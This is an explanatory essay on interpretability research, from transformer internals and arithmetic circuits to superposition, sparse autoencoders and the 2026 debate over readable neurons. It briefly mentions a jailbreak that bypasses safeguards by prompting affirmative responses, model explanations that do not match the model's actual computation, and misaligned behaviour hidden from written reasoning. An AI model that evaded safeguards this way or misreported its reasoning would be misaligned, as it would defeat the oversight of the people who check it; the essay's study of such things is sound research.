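# Why researchers could not explain false statements, memorisation and adversarial fragility in the language models of 2023

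## What it means to explain a language model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A chatbot produces an answer by repeatedly picking one of these words or fragments, adding it to the text and running the network again. The best-known model in 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. GPT-4 and its closest rivals were the frontier models of the time, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. They passed professional exams and wrote working code, but they also stated falsehoods, repeated passages of their training text word for word, and failed when someone gave them hostile inputs.

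Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the network predicts text well. The procedure the network uses to make its predictions is a by-product of training. Engineers do not program it, and they can build the network without understanding it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure from the finished network.

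### The parts of a transformer

GPT-4 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number up to about 1,000 is a single token. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called the embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this way of viewing the network. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

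Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a weight for each position so far, takes a weighted sum of the linearly transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. MLP neurons, the units in the model's feed-forward layers, work on one position at a time. Each computes a number, called its activation, from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. GPT-J, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

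At the end, the model multiplies the last state of the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each candidate next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

Because every component only ever added something to the stream, the final score splits into separate contributions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the logit of a candidate token *w* is

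$$\text{logit}_w = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a_{l,h} \cdot u_w + \sum_{l} m_l \cdot u_w$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding of the last input token, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head *h* in layer *l*, $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer *l*, and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to *w*. Each product measures how much that component raised or lowered the logit of *w*. The MLP output splits further into one contribution per neuron, $m_l = \sum_n g_{l,n} v_{l,n}$, where $g_{l,n}$ is a neuron's activation and $v_{l,n}$ is its fixed vector.

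*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama 3 8B answers the prompt "226 - 68 =". One neuron in layer 24 has a high activation on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its fixed vector slightly raises the logits of the tokens in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons raise the logits of different sets of numbers that also include 158, and together they give 158 the highest logit.

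Transformers rescale the stream before using it, and the scaling factor depends on the whole stream, so the equation separates the components' contributions cleanly only if one holds that factor fixed. The sum also counts only direct effects. An early head may add almost nothing to the logit itself and still matter a great deal, because a later neuron depends on what it added. The equation also holds for a network with random weights, so it cannot explain anything by itself. It is a way of recording what each component adds, and it is still in use. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (May 2026), which presents a method for tracing predictions, begins from the stream as a sum of component outputs.

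### Three failures, as an observer sees them

All three failures have definitions that make no reference to the inside of the model.

- A false statement is output that conflicts with the facts. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the company conceded that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts, the usual word for plausible falsehoods delivered with confidence.
- A verbatim copy is a stretch of output that matches a stretch of the training text token for token.
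- A breakdown under a chosen input occurs when someone picks an input in order to make the model fail, and it fails in a way that it does not on ordinary inputs. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, gives the example of safeguards against harmful requests. Users could often get past them simply by prompting the model to respond affirmatively.

Identifying a false statement requires knowing the facts, identifying copied text requires the source, and identifying an adversarial failure requires ordinary inputs for comparison. These categories overlap when a model recites a false sentence from its training data. They also do not group failures by cause, since two similar false answers may come from quite different computations.

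### Four kinds of account

Someone who asks why a model behaved as it did may want a description of the behaviour, a statistical cause in the training data, a correlation with internal activity, or a causal mechanism. These are easy to confuse. Arithmetic is a good example for comparing them because researchers have offered all four to explain the arithmetic of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

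*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested GPT-J on all 10,000 sums *a* + *b* in which *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 99. The model answered 80.5% correctly. This result describes the model's behaviour, which may be all that someone deciding whether to rely on it for sums needs. But it does not explain the errors, and the accuracy depends on how the questions are asked. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) used a similar set of additions, written as questions in words, and measured an accuracy of 1.6% when the prompt contained no worked examples and 88.2% when it contained two.

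Razeghi and colleagues looked for a cause in training. GPT-J's makers had released its training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, so anyone could count how often each number appears in it. GPT-J calculated more accurately with numbers that appeared more often. For multiplication with two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23, a gap we would not expect if it had learned the ordinary procedure for multiplication.

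This is good evidence that the training data matters, but weaker evidence that frequency causes the gap, because the researchers did not train a second model on data with altered counts. Round numbers are common in text but also easy to multiply, and that ease could account for some of the gap. Even if frequency is the cause, the finding does not show what the network computes differently when the input contains a 23.

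Explaining a language model's behaviour requires looking at its activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those activations. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied GPT-J and three other models, trained probes to pick out the answer to a calculation from among 1,000 possibilities. In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe in most detail, this worked well only at the last token position and only from layer 16 onwards, so the answer is present in the residual stream from about that point. But a probe shows only a correlation. It can succeed on activations that have no influence on the output, so its success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

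A causal explanation requires intervening in the computation. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "226 - 68 =", replaced one component's activation with its value from a different calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They repeated this for every component and found that few attention heads mattered, while most MLP layers did. In the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the calculations right. They sorted 91% of these neurons into simple rules, such as "the result lies in this range" or "the first number is even". When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the calculations it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They call this mechanism, in which many simple rules each slightly boost the right answer, a bag of heuristics.

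The same work offers an explanation of errors. When the model got a calculation wrong, the applicable neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct token than when it got one right. Too few applicable rules can't explain this, because wrong answers had more applicable neurons than right ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a different mechanism in the same model. They argue that GPT-J represents a number as a point on a helix, built from a straight line and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two addends to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, much like adding hours on a clock face, and later layers convert that helix into logits. To test this, they replaced the model's real activation for a number with the nine-parameter helix they had fitted to it. At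 the best layer, restoring the real activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, while the helix raised it by 7.21 and a generic nine-number summary of the same activations raised it by 6.13.

Both accounts rest on interventions, but they disagree about whether GPT-J follows one algorithm or many rules of thumb. They may be partly compatible, because someone examining neurons one by one could see a circle of period 2 as a neuron that responds to even numbers. But even for two-digit addition, a successful intervention does not prove that an explanation is complete or that it is the only one available.

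### What counts as understanding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. It proposes that we understand a network's decision-making if we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)" or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

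Predicting a model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs is a very high standard, but the definition also accepts knowledge that serves a practical goal, which may involve only a few components. By this measure, the work on arithmetic succeeds in part. Given a new calculation, Nikankin and colleagues can identify neurons whose removal will make the model's answer wrong, which gives them real control over its behaviour. They cannot reliably predict which calculations the model will get wrong, because a slight difference between the averages for 50 right and 50 wrong answers is not enough to predict any single case. The definition excludes much that is often called explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a plausible account of a neuron, unless someone can use it for prediction or a practical goal.

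Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of getting there into three steps, the same ones an engineer would follow with an unfamiliar engine:

1. Decomposition: break the network into simpler parts.
2. Description: form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact.
3. Validation: test whether the hypotheses are correct.

If a test fails, the researcher goes back and changes either the description or the way of dividing up the network. To explain one particular behaviour, the researcher usually also has to trace which parts take part in it, after dividing up the network and before describing the parts. For arithmetic, researchers divided the network into heads and neurons, used patching to find the ones that mattered, gave descriptions such as "fires when the result is between 150 and 180", and tested them by switching neurons off.

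Each step can go wrong independently. Many neurons, the obvious parts to choose, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers commonly attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions. Descriptions can mislead because people can find a convincing pattern in the inputs that excite even an arbitrarily chosen direction in a network. Sharkey and colleagues complain that their own field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They also warn that researchers have picked tasks because they are simple to define and study, which makes explaining models look easier than it is. Arithmetic is such a task, with short prompts and a right answer that fits in one token. Explaining why GPT-4 invented a particular court case or citation offers none of these advantages.

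### The judgement of 2023

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) set out to summarise views that were fairly widely shared among the people building these systems. His fifth point was that experts could not yet interpret the models' inner workings. Crude tools could test whether a model represented a few specific kinds of information, but as of early 2023 no technique could satisfactorily describe the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a given output.

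Bowman gave several reasons why researchers could not explain the models' behaviour. The networks have hundreds of billions of connections, some of which are used many times in processing a single piece of text, and he concluded that any precise explanation would be too complex for a human to follow. Methods that seemed to give insight had later proved badly misleading. Researchers also could not rely on asking the model, because the reasons a model gives do not reliably match the process that produced its answer.

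The argument from complexity is probably too strong. An explanation does not have to list every connection, and later work on arithmetic found that a small share of neurons could account for most of one behaviour. That work does not show that harder behaviours can be explained as compactly, so Bowman's pessimism may still be justified for them.

The UK government published its assessment in October, for the AI Safety Summit it was about to host. An expert panel that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the paper, which did not represent official policy. The paper described frontier models as black boxes even to their developers, who could observe what the models did but understood little about the mechanisms responsible. It reported that mechanistic interpretability had so far explained only "a small fraction of behaviours in toy models", which were far smaller and less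 capable than the deployed systems.

That was a little unfair to the field, since by then researchers had also traced a grammatical behaviour in GPT-2, a small model but not a toy. Still, the gap in scale was real. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues had worked out how transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs operated, and they acknowledged much less success with MLP layers. GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, had 96 layers and included MLPs.

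### Who could look inside

A more basic obstacle for most researchers was that they did not have the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained to predict text using public and licensed data and then trained further with human feedback. It withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, how the dataset was constructed and the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

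Outsiders could describe GPT-4's behaviour as thoroughly as they liked by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. They could not count how often terms appeared in its training corpus, as Razeghi and colleagues did for GPT-J, because OpenAI had not released the corpus. For the same reason, they could confirm that a passage was a copy only if they found the original somewhere else. They could not use probes or patching, since both need access to the model's activations.

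OpenAI's own staff offered little explanation in public. When asked how the company had reduced GPT-4's tendency to hallucinate, Ilya Sutskever replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate" (Fortune, 2023). His colleague Jakub Pachocki went slightly further with a loose statistical explanation, pointing to the model's greater size and the larger amount of training data.

Disclosure did not improve much afterwards. In May 2024, Stanford's transparency index still gave GPT-4 zero for disclosing the size of its training data (Stanford CRFM, *OpenAI*, 2024). *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces a longer decline, from a large research paper for GPT-3 to scattered system cards, launch posts and model pages for the GPT-5 series.

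Secrecy explains why outsiders could not study GPT-4 from within, but not why insiders had so little to report. The UK government's description of black boxes applied to insiders as well, because although they held the parameters and could run any experiment they wanted, they lacked methods that worked at that scale. Results on the companies' own production models followed in 2024, when OpenAI researchers trained a second network to rewrite GPT-4's activations as combinations of items from a dictionary of 16 million. Sharkey and colleagues report that when the rewritten activations were put back into GPT-4, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For addition, they found a circuit that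 combines lookup tables for memorised facts with a separate pathway for estimating the rough size of the answer. A revised version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts this circuit with the clean digit-by-digit algorithms of small models built only for arithmetic.

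## Neurons, superposition and learned features

Researchers have to identify the parts of a network before they can explain what each part does, and in 2023 they did not agree on what the parts were. The MLP neuron was the obvious candidate because a model has a fixed list of neurons, each neuron produces one number per token, and researchers can switch any of them off to see what changes. If every neuron responded to one recognisable property of the text, researchers could explain an answer by listing the active neurons and what each added to the logits. The neuron in Llama 3 8B that responds to results between 150 and 180 comes close to this.

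Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active isn't enough to tell which of the four it has responded to. Its output doesn't distinguish them either, because the neuron adds the same fixed vector in all four cases.

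Researchers who gave up on interpreting individual neurons mostly turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. But there are infinitely many directions, and researchers are not given a list of the ones that matter.

Researchers had not settled on a definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input, but "cat plus car" would then be as much a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a model had learned but people had not yet discovered. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that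 this was slightly circular. This definition is also hard to apply because it refers to a larger network that may not exist.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons with the superposition hypothesis. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, if it can tolerate some interference between the features. Each feature would then involve many neurons, and each neuron would help represent many features.

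The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the features are present with strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the activation is

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$$

A later component can read the first feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_1$. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is minus one half, so the result is

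$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$$

The reading is the correct value minus half the strength of each other active feature. Whether this error matters depends on how many features are active at once. In the table, every active feature has a strength of 1, and the readings have gone through a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
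|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference. Two active features come out at half strength, and three cancel completely, giving the same output as when none is active. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Of the inputs that contain any of the three, 99% contain exactly one, and the network reproduces these perfectly. If each feature were present in half of inputs, only 43% would contain exactly one. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time. This is plausible for language, since most tokens have nothing to do with any given person or subject.

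For any number of features, the reading of feature *i* is

$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is small if the directions are nearly at right angles, which makes the dot products small, or if few other features are active, which makes most of the $x_j$ zero. A network can also subtract a small constant before the ReLU, which removes weak positive interference but slightly weakens the signal.

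Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements. They generated artificial features of differing importance and trained small networks to compress them into fewer dimensions and recover them. Networks without a ReLU kept as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest, however rarely the features appeared. Networks with a ReLU did the same when the features were always present. When a ReLU network had five features to fit into two dimensions and each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. It stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

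*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that superposition can happen in toy networks, but called it "very unclear" what to generalise from them, so it is uncertain whether superposition accounts for polysemantic neurons in real language models. The paper also reported early evidence that interference might make networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For example, a network may store its features at right angles, with no interference, along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

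Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that four kinds of context, A to D, are equally common and never coincide, and that each calls for its own next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network gets A right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the network always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to avoid superposition by training models in which few neurons were active at a time, but they still got polysemantic neurons even when they allowed only one to be active. They decided instead to take an ordinary model and separate its features after training.

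### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Its input is a list of activations $h$ from one place in the model at one token, for example the 512 activations of a small MLP layer. The encoder computes a number for each dictionary item:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

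It subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$, compares what remains with each row of the matrix $W_e$, adds a bias $b_e$, and sets negative results to zero. The outcome, $f$, is the sparse code. It may have thousands of entries, but after successful training nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the few that are not:

$$\hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

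Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and these directions are the learned features. Training adjusts the matrices, biases and directions to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over a great many activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the code, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. If the directions could have any length, training could evade the penalty by making the codes tiny and the directions huge.

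The three arrows show why the penalty helps. Suppose only the second feature is active, so that $h = w_2$, or (−0.5, 0.87) in coordinates. A dictionary containing the three arrows rebuilds $h$ exactly with one entry of size 1. A dictionary containing the two neuron axes, each in both signs because codes cannot be negative, also rebuilds it exactly, but needs two entries with a total size of 1.37. The reconstruction term is the same for both dictionaries, but the penalty is lower for the three arrows, which are the true features.

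The penalty also makes the autoencoder always understate the strength of the features it finds. For one feature of strength 1, the loss is lowest when the code is $1 - \lambda/2$. Raising $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions. The loss does not reward a feature for being understandable or for affecting the model's output, so researchers have to check both separately. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and did not find a satisfactory one.

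### The one-layer experiment

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to small multi-layer models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a much more detailed study of a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. In a model that shallow, a feature's effect on the logits is almost linear, which makes it easy to calculate. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the model's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

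One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Even the neuron whose activity most closely matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature in the first model.

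The researchers had picked such features because they were easy to test. To judge typical ones, one team member scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, since many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at the inputs that excite them most. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. For features it was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A single rater from the team is weak evidence of how others would judge, but the gap is large.

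The dictionary did not capture everything. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

That larger dictionary raised a new difficulty, which the paper calls feature splitting. In the 512-item dictionary, one feature responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In the 4,096-item dictionary, three do, including one for single digits. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Each of these features may be sensible, but it is hard to say how many features the model has, because the count depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really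 made of features or features are just a convenient description.

### Larger models, and what the reconstruction lost

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Some represented famous places, errors in code, flattery and deception. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal range made the model describe itself as the bridge, so the feature clearly had some influence on the output. However, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active, and the reconstructions accounted for as little as 65% of the variance in the activations. Variance is also an awkward measure, because a small component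 of the activations can strongly affect what the model writes.

For GPT-4, OpenAI used an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest codes and sets the others to zero. This avoids the systematic understatement, but when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it still did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Someone who uses these features to explain a false statement is therefore explaining a slightly different network, and can't assume that the cause of the falsehood survived the reconstruction.

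### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. In early 2025 several groups checked this by comparing sparse autoencoders with cheaper tools on practical tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 classification datasets to compare probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on an autoencoder's features. They chose conditions in which good features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Adding the autoencoder probes to a toolkit of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A simple linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of message it had not seen in training, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on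 these new kinds. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for steering what a model writes and for detecting concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. Ordinary prompting was best for steering, and taking the average difference between activations with and without a concept was best for detecting it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

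These results weaken the case for autoencoders as detectors more than the case for using them to explore. An autoencoder, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples, so it can suggest features that nobody thought to look for. But if its dictionary had isolated the parts the model computes with, one would expect it to help when labels are scarce or wrong, and on the whole it did not.

A more basic objection is to the idea that features are directions. On that view, adding more of a direction should strengthen one concept, and adding two directions should combine two concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a common language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how much of it was added. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered towards their own task but together steered towards an unrelated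 one. One could reply that these directions were found by optimisation and that the model would never use them by itself. Hewitt answers that directions from a sparse autoencoder are no more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural". The experiments show that a direction's effect at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at another, though they do not show that all features are nonlinear.

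### The return to neurons

All this work assumed that neurons were unusable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Arora and Wu, who had also led *AxBench*, and their colleagues built a method for tracing computations directly through these neurons.

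The broadest criticism came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata had helped produce some of the original evidence for polysemantic neurons, which came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a much-cited neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A published circuit from the same network seemed to show it storing the concept of a car across a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now considers this a misinterpretation, because no later neuron reads that combination.

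Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100% in the retrained version. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were still interpretable, but the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had many for particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller networks should instead have had more neurons that mixed unrelated features.

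From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In models like Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two numbers, and the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add its fixed vector or subtract it. Counting each sign separately makes sense because the two have opposite effects, but it also means that a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one per sign, counts as two clean units.

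In Cammarata's account, much of what had looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron extending its response from the first thing it detected to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters. Cammarata says that the audit's percentage depends on judgements about how weak an activation to count and what to call one thing.

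*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts at every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and what later neurons did with its output, and grouped its activations by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others. Short written descriptions of the neurons also predicted much of when they would fire. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

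Anthropic published similar findings later in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, as earlier work had found, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

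That 1% is consistent with the polysemantic neurons of 2023. A neuron that responds sometimes to Korean and sometimes to HTTP requests might never contribute both meanings at once, so it would pass the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has one meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. The same unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, fails the input criterion but does well on causal role. The disagreement between 2023 and 2026 is therefore partly about which criterion to use. Causal role is probably the better one for explaining an output, but explaining why the neuron fired still requires understanding its inputs.

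Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks like those on which sparse autoencoders had failed. Neurons chosen without training detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. These findings do not overturn the 2025 result on detection, but neurons need no training and, because they are part of the model itself, introduce no reconstruction error.

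### What the sceptics dispute

The most detailed reply concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep at each token if its loss may rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%. Within each family of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have far more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

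Goodfire's 7.8% also left out an expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons by inneratom-ai's calculation, although ranking all of them together reduces the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but it had not checked this in the model Goodfire used. It had also not yet tested Cammarata's 90%.

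These counts come from a demanding test, in which the neurons kept must preserve nearly all of the model's predictions on general text. Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 per layer for arithmetic. The counts are still evidence against the idea that clean neurons would make a large model readable as a whole.

testingthewaters (2026) raises another doubt in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which documents Goodfire's results rest on. testingthewaters would like to see the methods tried on gibberish, on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and on malicious prompts. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour well on ordinary web text may predict it poorly when someone has chosen the input to make the model fail.

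Not everyone accepts that the MLP neurons are clean. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) still described them as polysemantic. Their main concern would remain even if the units were clean. All the units communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to give each its own channel, so two unrelated units can appear, from the weights, to be strongly connected. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream has more need of compression and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

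### The networks or the tools

The model, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron readable all changed between 2023 and 2026, so comparing the two years cannot show whether researchers in 2023 only lacked the tools to read neurons. Some evidence suggests that the networks themselves also made neurons hard to read.

In the best-controlled experiment, Cammarata changed InceptionV1's architecture but kept its size and data the same, and the last layer went from almost illegible to almost entirely legible. This suggests that the original network itself was harder to understand. AlexNet, another old image classifier, fits the pattern. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that its neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most.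 But tools mattered for InceptionV1 too. Cammarata retrained the original design, watched its least legible neurons develop, and found that they were spreading into neighbouring concepts.

It is less clear why the neurons of the 2023 one-layer language model were hard to interpret. Looking at outputs might not have helped, since the rating scheme already took the neurons' effect on the logits into account. There were also no negative activations to separate from positive ones, because the neurons used a ReLU. The model may have been too small, with 512 neurons for all of its training text, while the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million. The method may also explain the difference, since one person rated those neurons by hand, whereas Goodfire's research agents can run experiments on each neuron. Running the 2026 methods on the 2023 model would distinguish between these explanations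 and take little compute.

OpenAI has not said what kind of neurons GPT-4 has, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles the models that Goodfire finds legible. But the later work suggests that many researchers were too confident in dismissing neurons. They had good evidence of polysemantic neurons in a few small or old networks, but much weaker evidence that superposition was the cause or that larger language models would be the same.

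The question has also become somewhat less urgent at Anthropic, which did much to popularise sparse autoencoders. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the company's interpretability team had moved away over the past year from its long-standing aim of decomposing whole models into understandable components. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and on finding out what caused particular unwanted actions.

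## Tracing a computation through the model

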